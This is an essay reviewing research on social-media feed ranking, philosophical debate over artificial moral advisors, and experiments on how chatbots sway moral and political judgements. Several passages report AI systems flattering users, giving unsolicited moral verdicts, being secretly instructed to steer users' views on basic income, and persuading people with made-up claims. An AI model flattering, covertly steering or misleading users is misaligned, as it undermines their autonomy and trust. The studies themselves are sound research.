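Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested the effects of feed ranking during the 2020 US election. They gave a random group of users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the algorithmic one. The results, published in 2023, showed that these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In related experiments published the same year, researchers showed users fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded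 sources, and again found no effect on attitudes.

A later experiment on X shows how the ranking could matter despite these results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

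Specific opinions also shifted. About 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not measurably change.

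Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and suggest that people keep following them after returning to a chronological feed. If so, the Meta experiments may have tested the ranking after it had already changed which accounts people followed. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose, and they may react differently from people who accept the default.

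*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with feed rankings that the researchers designed themselves. They recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 election. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. *Science* published the final version of the study in November 2025.

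After a week of altered feeds, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but the researchers found no lasting effect on either. Across all groups, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so most of them could not evaluate the change.

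In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the longest of these experiments and found the smallest effect. They tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. The rankings promoted, for example, constructive posts, reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together they reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

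Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that adopted such a ranking might see a larger effect. The platform would also be deciding how its users ought to feel about their opponents. Anyone who objects to feeds because people should form their own attitudes has to consider that objection here too, even if they approve of the result.

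### From political attitudes to values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's distinction between values and attitudes. Values such as caring, tradition and achievement serve as standards across many situations, while attitudes concern particular things. By that definition, an opinion of Zelensky is an attitude, as is warmth towards a party, which may depend on what someone believes its supporters are like.

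Policy priorities are closer to values, because ranking crime above health care involves weighing one good against another. These priorities shifted by 0.11 standard deviations when people switched to X's algorithm. But a person who has read many posts about crime may come to believe that crime is more common without valuing safety any more than before. The experiments therefore show that feeds can change political judgements within weeks, but not whether they change the values behind them.

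These experiments do not show that values are safe either. Values may take years to change, and none of the experiments lasted longer than about six months. Application capture would also be hard to detect with a questionnaire about general values, since people would go on naming the same values while applying them differently. It would first appear as changed opinions on particular issues, although people also change their opinions for good reasons.

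Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did measure values, though for a different purpose. They let X users set sliders for 19 of Schwartz's values and re-ranked their feeds to match. The new order was almost uncorrelated with X's own (0.06 on average), so X's ranking evidently does not sort posts by the values people choose when asked. In a simpler test with one value at a time, participants could tell which feed reflected that value in 76% of trials, but this became harder when they combined several. The sliders give users control over weights that a platform normally sets. Nguyen's warning still applies, because a slider is also a simplified, numerical version of a value, but users can move it if the result does not suit them.

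## Should people take moral advice from machines? The debate from 2015 to 2026

Sliders that re-rank a feed by a user's chosen values are a small version of an older proposal. In 2015 the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen imagined software in which a person would rank her values and receive a recommendation for the action that best fitted the ranking. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) developed the idea in more detail in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*.

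### Advisors that apply the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu begin with the example of someone who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup. She doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up, so she often fails to meet her own standard. People also make judgements that conflict with their principles, as when a committed egalitarian has racist intuitions. And they fail to act on good judgements because of weak will or even low blood sugar.

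The advisor would first have to learn the user's principles. Few people can state a moral theory, so it would ask what she thinks is right in various situations and work out rules from her answers. It would then gather the facts that those rules make relevant. If she cared about animals and was choosing where to eat, it would find out how a restaurant's suppliers treat the animals they raise. Finally, it would rank her options by how well they met her standards and leave the choice to her. It would only tell her what she ought to do if she holds certain principles.

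The advisor could also expose conflicts in a user's views. Suppose she says she wants to do as much good as possible for anyone, anywhere, and the advisor tells her to give away half her income, which she finds excessive. She might settle on giving a third, accept a larger duty than she had expected, or decide that she does not believe in the principle. When people adjust their principles and particular judgements to fit each other, philosophers call the result "reflective equilibrium".

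Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, call this kind of help "auxiliary", in contrast to an "exhaustive" system, which would apply its designers' morality and leave people only to obey. They object to exhaustive systems because people disagree about which moral theory to use, the designers could make mistakes, and the system would keep morality from changing. A nineteenth-century version might have preserved that century's views on slavery and the role of women. They also doubt that a computer could have the emotional sensitivity that moral judgement requires. Their example is a man who is about to boil some unfamiliar shellfish when the animals speak to him. This last objection is much weaker now, because a current chatbot would recognise that talking shellfish raise a moral question, whether or not it feels anything.

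The auxiliary advisor would do more than apply the user's values. Giubilini and Savulescu want experts to install "moral filters" so that it never recommends killing or stealing, although they admit that either can occasionally be right. They also hope it will lead users towards more objective moral codes and perhaps act as a "persuader".

Lara and Deckers instead object that the user remains too passive. Once she has entered her values, she only accepts or rejects the results and never needs to see how they follow from those values. In their own "Socratic" version, she proposes an answer first and the software questions it. It might ask what she means by a word, point out that a factual claim lacks evidence or that two of her judgements conflict, or warn her that she has slept too little to think well. She makes the final decision. Lara and Deckers want the system to favour no particular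 values, but any program has to select its questions, and asking whether she has thought about the animals pushes her in a different direction from asking whether she has thought about the farmers.

### Who pays for bad judgement

Some moral errors lead to deaths. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that plague outbreaks in India and Zaire in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not. People react more strongly to a rare disaster than to a familiar one. Thoughtful and sincere people have also defended slavery and denied women the vote.

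This record supports a strong argument for taking better advice wherever it comes from. Someone who works out a moral question alone gets the benefits that Mill described, such as better judgement, but other people often suffer from her mistakes. A judge may become wiser by sentencing without help, but a defendant may spend extra years in prison because the judge made a mistake. The Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* concedes that if algorithms handle such problems better, a refusal to defer "starts to look like negligence".

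The essay nevertheless rejects deference, drawing on Adam Smith. Smith thought that people learn to judge themselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would see them, and learn to care about strangers by first caring about those close to them. This account of how people develop a conscience is plausible, but it answers the argument about victims only if people who stopped practising moral judgment would eventually do more harm than the machine's advice had prevented.

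The history of slavery also supports the other side. An advisor trained on the respectable opinion of 1750 might have defended slavery fluently, and abolitionists had to trust their own judgement against most of the authorities of their day. The argument therefore works only if the advisor is morally better than the society that built it and users have some way of knowing this.

A more modest argument for taking moral advice from machines is that they could make it easier to get. Scientific American quotes the business professor Christian Terwiesch and his co-authors, who welcome the prospect of everyone having good ethical advice at any time. This could matter most to people who have nobody wise to ask, or who have a question about sex they would be embarrassed to ask a friend.

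### Knowing that something is wrong and understanding why

Philosophers were debating whether people should defer to artificial moral advisors before anyone had built a convincing one. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell 2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Relying on the map seems reasonable but relying on Google Morals seems odd, and if both give correct answers, something other than accuracy must explain the difference.

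Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that people who defer on moral questions miss out on understanding. Suppose an app tells a man that it was wrong to read his sister's diary. He may now know that it was wrong, but on Hills's account he understands why only if he has six abilities. He can follow the explanation that his sister had not agreed, and he can give it in his own words. He can conclude that reading the diary was wrong from the fact alone that she had not agreed, and he can work out the reason when told only that it was wrong. He can also make each of these two inferences in similar cases, such as reading the messages on a friend's phone.

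People develop these abilities through practice, so they cannot get them from a verdict alone. Hills also thinks these abilities affect the moral worth of what a person does. A shopkeeper who gives the right change merely because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reason that makes it right. Julia Markovits disagrees. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, and Markovits thinks acting on moral advice can be equally creditable.

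Howell argues that the damage is to a person's character. In a virtuous person, beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. Someone who learns from an app that he should help the needy may believe it without caring, fail to notice when people need help, and not know how the belief relates to his others. Hills replies that moral intuitions can be just as isolated, since someone can simply "see" that helping is right and still not care much. Trusting a reliable source might also be a first step, with the right feelings developing later.

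The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is better than mere knowledge, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on moral testimony. A person would not necessarily understand more by ignoring a reliable source. If the man had been sure that reading the diary was harmless, the app's verdict would have given him a reason to look for what he had missed.

Hills's objection also covers less of what chatbots do than the Google Morals example suggests. It concerns "pure" moral testimony, which gives a verdict without reasons, and she does not object to advice that the listener critically assesses. A chatbot usually gives reasons and will answer objections to them. Hills's objection applies to users who skip the reasons or accept whatever reasons they get.

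### When deferring is the responsible choice

Sometimes a person should defer even without understanding. Hills discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about a man, Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and racism but struggles to recognise any but the most blatant cases. Some women tell him that certain men who want to join their group are sexist. He cannot see why, even when they explain. Jones thinks he should take their word for it. If he waits until he understands, the women may have to put up with the men in the meantime.

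Hills agrees that people with biased or flawed judgement may do better to defer. She compares them to a drinker who cannot stop at one glass and so should not copy a temperate person who can. This is an important concession to the case for machine advice, because it makes deference part of taking responsibility for one's own defects. But Peter has to know that his judgement is poor and that the women's is better. Many slave-owners would not have known that their own judgement was poor.

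Another objection draws on Iskra Fileva's view, reported by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) in *Rage against the authority machines*, that everyone has a duty to contribute moral reasoning to the community. People who always defer rely on other people's thinking without contributing their own, and they leave the priests, parents or philosophers they defer to with no one to catch their mistakes. If hundreds of millions of people deferred to the same chatbot, its mistakes would do more harm and be less likely to meet resistance.

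### What Raz's account allows

Under Joseph Raz's test, Peter's kind of deference is justified when people act better on their own reasons by following an authority. Raz also held that the authority should base its directive on those same reasons. The directive then replaces a person's own weighing of them, just as two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator agree to stop arguing about who was right. A chatbot cannot give orders, but a user who treats its answers as final puts it in much the same role.

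Suppose a trustee of a small charity has to choose which of two families gets each hardship grant. He wants to help the needier family, but well-written letters sway him, and he chooses correctly 70% of the time. A program designed to do the same chooses correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of his. In 27% of cases the program will be right and he will be wrong, and in 7% he will be right and the program wrong, so the program will be right in about 79% of their disagreements (27 out of 34). If he overrules it whenever they disagree, he will still be right only 70% of the time.

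The trustee can choose correctly more than 90% of the time only by recognising some of the cases in which the program has failed. Raz allowed for clear mistakes, which a person can spot without repeating all the reasoning. If the program awards a grant to a family that has already moved away, the trustee should ignore that decision. The program also has authority only over people who judge need less well than it does, so an experienced social worker who chooses correctly 95% of the time has no reason to obey it.

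In this example, the trustee supplied the aim, and he could later check who had really been in need. Suppose he now asks the program whether to keep giving his weekends to the charity or spend them painting. Raz's test does not automatically exclude such questions, because people can have reasons they do not recognise. A man determined to take revenge has good reasons to give it up, and he might comply with them better by listening to a machine.

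But it is much harder to show that a machine is good at choosing ultimate aims. No one will be able to tell from later records whether painting was the right choice, and anyone grading the machine would have to rely on their own view of what makes a life go well. If the reasons favour neither life, there is no correct answer for the machine to find. Choosing between two good ways of life also seems to fall under Raz's exception, as choosing a spouse does. A reliable machine could therefore have some authority over which aims are wrong, but a far weaker claim to tell the trustee which acceptable aim to live by.

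### Whether machines are more reliable

The figures of 70% and 90% are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. *Limitations of Computational Morality* contrasts moral advisers with cancer-detection systems, which researchers can test for safety because each has one well-defined job. A chatbot may act as adviser, therapist and companion to the same person.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. Most of the tests used ready-made scenarios and focused on whether a model's answers matched human judgements. A match can show at most that a model is as good as the people it was compared with. *Position* (2026) adds that a model may reflect human values without being able to apply moral principles correctly to a particular case.

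Some known differences between the moral judgements of models and people are not encouraging. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the values that models and people cited when explaining their verdicts on moral dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of the humans'. This doesn't prove that the models judged worse, since the human answers came from many people, any one of whom might also rely on a few values. But a person who consults one model may hear less variety than she would from a group of friends. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites findings that models tend to protect users' good opinion of themselves, and that different models often disagree about everyday dilemmas.

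The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more favorable. It credits models with exceptional ability at one kind of normative reasoning because they decide so well, for millions of users, which requests to answer and which to deflect. That is evidence of skill in judging what a model should help with, but what its users should care about is a different question.

Training a machine on experts would not remove the difficulty. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics. An ethicist rated how possible responses to various cases affected four duties, such as respect for a patient's autonomy, and judged which response was right overall. The program learned to predict her judgments on new cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its users received an imitation of one expert's opinion.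 Modern language models learn from vast numbers of people, but their developers still influence which side of a disagreement a model takes.

### Moral deskilling

Even reliable advice could leave people worse at judging for themselves. Shannon Vallor called this "moral deskilling" in a 2015 paper. She argued that people acquire moral skills through repeated practice in suitable conditions, so a technology that removes the practice can also remove the skill. Landes and colleagues compare this with satellite navigation, whose habitual users lose some of their ability to find their way. This loss matters little while the phone works, but Vallor thinks moral skills are different because they help form a person's character. In her view, people who could not act justly or compassionately without a device would be diminished.

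A common reply is that people's skills shift when technology changes. Yang's *Against Moral Deference* (2026) argues that machines could take over tiring, lower-level tasks and free people's attention for harder moral reasoning. People could also learn from cases where they and the machine disagree. Similarly, professional players of the board game Go improved after observing how AI systems played.

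Landes and colleagues answer that becoming a better cook or driver would not make up for becoming a worse judge of right and wrong. That is true, but Yang expects people to exchange one moral skill for another. A manager who no longer has to check each week's rota for fairness might spend the time listening to her staff. But she might spend it on something else, and listening well may depend on what she learned from checking the rotas. The Go players improved because they studied the machine's moves and kept playing. Someone who only copied the moves would have won more games without getting much better at Go.

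### Values that do not form a system

Queloz (2025) argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that the nature of values limits what any machine advisor can do. Facts about geography support one another, so anyone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can work out that Prague is east of Paris. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that all truths are connected in this way, so a language model could use the connections to fill gaps and correct errors in the text it learned from.

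Queloz thinks values are much less helpful than facts to a model working out a new case. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict, and that no common unit or fixed order of priority settles every conflict. Honesty may require a doctor to tell a patient something that kindness would have her keep quiet. Whichever value she follows, she may reasonably regret not doing what the other required. Neither value has to be mistaken for them to conflict, whereas if two maps disagree about where Prague is, one of them is wrong. A model therefore cannot work out from settled cases how much kindness should count in a new one, at least not in the way it could work out a missing fact about Prague.

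Models can still help people notice what is at stake. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that generates a hundred considerations for a situation, discards the less relevant ones, and scores the rest for relevance. He thinks such lists are useful reminders. But the scores reflect how likely another model, GPT-4, was to mention a value in that kind of situation, not how important the value is to the person who has to act.

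Queloz adds that "What should I do?" can be two questions. One asks which action the relevant considerations favour, and a good adviser could answer it. The other can remain after the first is answered. A woman may know that she ought to visit her aunt but would much rather go to the beach, and only she can make up her mind. Even if she resolves always to obey the machine, he says, she must still decide when and how to act.

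This second point is correct but does little to show that she should think for herself. She could ask the machine about the timing too, and the decision would still formally be hers, much as Sartre's student would have been responsible for choosing his priest. Queloz accepts that the point would hold even if values formed a perfect system. His argument about missing connections is more specific to machines, but it depends on pluralism, which utilitarians reject. People also have to judge new conflicts without a system to guide them. Still, his argument is a good reason not to infer that a model is wise about values because it is excellent at geography or mathematics.

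An advisor might overcome the problem by learning what matters to each user. Giubilini and several colleagues moved in this direction in 2024 with *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*. The paper criticises earlier proposals, including Giubilini and Savulescu's own, for overlooking that people's values often change and that people do not always recognise their own values. But an advisor that learns from someone's past decisions may hold her to values she is outgrowing. Muriel Leuenberger has argued that because such decisions are personal, there is reason to prefer general advisors to personalised ones. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) replied that both kinds have fundamental limitations.

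Personalised advisors also give power to whoever runs them. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) warns that the advisors could treat an injustice as a personal challenge for the user to overcome. An underpaid worker who needs a union, for example, might be advised to become more resilient. The commentary also warns of manipulation. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) answers that his own design would rule out interference by third parties if developers honoured it, but a company with a reason to interfere would also have a reason not to honour the design.

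### Advisors that inspire

Landes and colleagues propose to avoid deference by designing advisors as "inspiration machines" rather than "authority machines". If a man tells his friend that it is raining, her belief depends on his reliability, but if he points to the window, she can see for herself. An inspiration machine would do the equivalent of pointing. One advantage is that the user does not first have to settle whether the machine is a moral expert, since a remark can prompt a good thought even if the speaker is joking or wrong.

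Landes and colleagues favour Lara and Deckers's Socratic model, but asking questions is not enough. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as an instruction, while a plain statement can start someone thinking. The user has to treat the output as something to examine. Designers therefore have to make an advisor credible enough for people to take its suggestions seriously, but not so credible that they stop checking them. Landes and colleagues admit that this goes against the usual aim of digital assistants, which is to make choices easier.

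In *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels object to treating any machine as an oracle. People have improved morally by arguing with one another, often with the help of information technology, and Volkman and Gabriels think proposals for AI should build on that. A private conversation with even the best Socratic machine doesn't include other people who have a stake in the answer.

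Inspiration also has a drawback when the user's judgement is poor. Peter had already heard the women's reasons and could not see why they mattered, so more questions might not have changed his mind. A plain verdict would have helped the women more, and he could have kept trying to understand it after the group had turned the men away.

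## What experiments show about chatbots and moral judgement, 2023 to 2026

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have tested whether chatbots change people's moral judgements. Some have also tried to find out whether people who change their minds weighed the chatbot's reasons or only accepted its verdict.

### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports one of the earliest experiments. Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They changed only the wording of the question, but ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one of the six.

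Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger into its path. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

The advice changed judgements in both versions, and by almost as much when participants knew it came from a chatbot. In the bridge version, whether most participants approved of pushing the stranger depended on which advice they had read. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without it. The judgements that participants thought they would have made without advice also differed according to which advice they had read, in much the same way as their real ones. If they had been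 able to discount the advice, those judgements should have been similar.

Krügel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT corrupts moral judgement. The conclusion is reasonable for the chatbot of December 2022, which gave contradictory advice on the same dilemma and so couldn't improve everyone's answer. A consistent adviser would push all its users the same way, which could be better or worse. The sample is a weakness because the researchers recruited 1,851 Americans but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both their adviser and its advice. They had planned this exclusion, but it removed the people who had paid least attention and whom the advice may have influenced least.

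Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, followed this up with two studies and 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice again influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, but it did not influence every decision. Judgements based on negative emotions were particularly hard to shift. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed both kinds of adviser more readily, but trust in AI did not predict who would be influenced.

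### Distrust of the adviser and praise for the advice

When asked directly, people say they trust machines less than humans on moral questions. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025), with 2,604 participants in total. Participants trusted a human moral adviser more than an artificial one even when both gave the same advice. They trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, such as accepting harm to a few people for the greater good. Even participants who agreed with a machine's decision expected to disagree with the machine in future more than with a human.

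In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate moral advice rather than advisers. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, raters slightly preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements to those of ordinary Americans. In a second comparison, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

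The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such findings because the column's questions are so difficult. The raters had no answer key, so their scores show which advice sounded better to them. That still matters because chatbot users also have to judge advice by how it sounds.

A person can distrust machines in general yet like a particular answer from one. Her distrust would protect her only if it led her to give that answer less weight.

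### Three experiments on deference

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how people respond to AI moral advice in everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online.

Study 1 had 189 participants in the United Kingdom. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for the selfish option and four for the unselfish option in each of six dilemmas. Participants read one side's advice and were told that it came either from ChatGPT or from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then marked on a 100-point scale what should be done. Those who read the selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read the unselfish advice. The adviser's name made no detectable difference to the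 answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In Study 2, 490 people judged a dilemma before and after reading advice. After the first judgement, they tried "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with instructions to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle idle teammates on a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useful version 38 and the useless one −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. All of them then read a piece of advice from Study 1, which they believed AdviceAI had just written.

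Their answers moved by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale, counting movement in either direction. Landes and colleagues found no sign that AdviceAI's earlier performance affected this. The study's statistical model implies that selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option, while unselfish advice moved them roughly 6 to 11 points the other way. Such advice may be less persuasive in general, because the researchers used only two dilemmas, both chosen from those in which the advice had worked in Study 1.

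Study 3 varied the reasons given for the advice. After trying the useful version of AdviceAI, 663 participants read a recommendation to choose the selfish option. One group got the supporting arguments from the earlier studies. Another got only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third got absurd arguments, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

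The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding the serious arguments made no detectable difference. The absurd arguments backfired, moving answers about 7 points towards the unselfish option.

Landes and his co-authors infer that participants were deferring, because removing the arguments did not weaken the advice, as it should have if the arguments had persuaded people. AdviceAI does not seem to have earned their trust either, since the useless version was just as persuasive in Study 2. The researchers suggest that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and accept it if nothing looks wrong. In an experiment published in 2026, Krügel's team also found that adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma did not make the advice more persuasive.

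Participants may have changed their minds without deferring to anyone. The appeal of $300 over $200 is obvious, and the restatement of the dilemma mentioned both prices, so reading it may have been enough to make some participants reconsider the extra $100. The serious arguments may also have been too weak to add much. Participants in Study 1 rated the quality of the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100 on average, and Study 3 did not test whether better arguments, or arguments for keeping the promise, would have made a difference.

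Participants in Studies 2 and 3 may also have wanted to be helpful, since they thought they were testing a new product. No group judged the dilemma twice without advice, so answering again could explain some of the change in people's judgements, but not all of it, because serious and absurd arguments moved people in opposite directions.

Deference still fits the results of all three studies better than careful weighing does. But the stakes, an uncle and $100, were imaginary, and people may take more care over decisions in their own lives. Landes himself helped to develop the proposal that artificial advisers should inspire users to think. If participants did defer, that would be awkward for the proposal, because even excellent reasons can't inspire thought in users who read only the recommendation.

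### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, in which no experimenter had set the topic. They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her own values, or her actions are misaligned with those values.

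Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If a chatbot convinces her that the forest is scrubland, it has distorted her view of reality. If she knows what the forest is like but the chatbot pressures her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest, it has distorted her value judgement. If she cares about the forest but submits a chatbot-written comment that doesn't reflect her view, her action is distorted.

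This definition concerns what happens in a particular situation, so it can apply to someone who is still able to weigh and revise her values. That makes it different from the worry that people will lose this ability. It also doesn't treat every case of deference as harmful, since a person can defer to someone and still act on her own values.

A transcript rarely reveals what the user truly values. The researchers therefore measured the potential for distortion, using the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each conversation that passed an initial screening. The table gives the levels of potential distortion for value judgements, with rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

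| Level | What happens in the conversation | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives | Most conversations |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on it for value judgements, such as whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 |
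| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to it | 1 in 2,100 |

The severe level is rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 48,000 severe cases daily. The count is uncertain because more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but not necessarily the same. The moderate level is just below severe and ten times as common, so rating even a small share of moderate cases as severe could inflate the count considerably.

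Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the most affected. About 8% had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The 8% covers beliefs and actions as well as value judgements, so it is not the share of users who let Claude set their values. In typical cases involving value judgements, users asked "am I wrong" or "what should I do". Claude called a partner "toxic" or told the user to leave, and users seldom objected.

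Anthropic emphasises that users actively seek these verdicts and are not passively manipulated, and the descriptions in the research support this. But Claude often gave a verdict when it could have asked what the user wanted from the relationship.

Users also seem to like such exchanges. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and their ratings covered the whole conversation. Even so, developers have reason for caution, because they train chatbots on human preferences.

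Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, gives high scores to disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out such answers and generated 32 responses to each. Choosing the highest-scoring responses did not much change how common disempowering ones were. Training with this model therefore might not make the problem worse, but it would not reliably fix it.

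The study detected no distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because a user whose values had shifted would seldom say so in the same conversation. Other distortions are easier to detect. A user may return to say that she immediately regretted sending a message Claude had written, or may describe confronting someone over an imaginary conspiracy. The researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%.

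The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a person's values changed over several months. They would probably have found few cases or none even if Claude were changing many people's values. But in the separate set of rated conversations, they report below-average approval for exchanges with signs of actual value distortion, so their method apparently flagged some cases there.

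### Persuasion by a chatbot that is trying

Claude's users were mostly asking for advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots used to change people's minds. The paper, which first appeared in June 2026, covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

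The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win bonuses. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than untrained members of the public. Giving the debaters a tool to practise against the AI and study its answers did not significantly improve their results.

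In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. Participants may have given more because they learned what a small gift can achieve, without coming to care more about children.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it would be better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at recognising when their partner had made things up.

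Study 3 by Landes and his co-authors, in which adding reasons made no difference, does not necessarily contradict this, because reading four sentences about a laptop is very different from a 14-minute debate about policy. More claims could give people more to think about, or could simply make a case look strong. If the second explanation is right, participants in both experiments were reacting to signs that the advice was sound without checking whether it was. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

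### Eight weeks of covert argument

Persuasion experiments usually require participants to discuss the issue being studied. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when participants can talk about whatever they like. They built their own chatbot and recruited American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different groups for another eight weeks.

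One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only where this seemed natural, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of their members had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

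One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument (0.034). Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by 1 point after the covert argument. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, although the covert argument's effect on the broader measure of opinion was just large enough to be statistically significant.

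The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Limited exposure does not fully explain the weak effect, because people whose earlier conversations suggested that they would give the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more often but were no more persuaded. A few sentences about basic income during a conversation about something else may not be enough to change anyone's mind.

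Some users also noticed the steering. On average, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company would face the same reaction if it tried to steer its customers secretly, and that outsiders could detect the steering by comparing the chatbot's answers over time.

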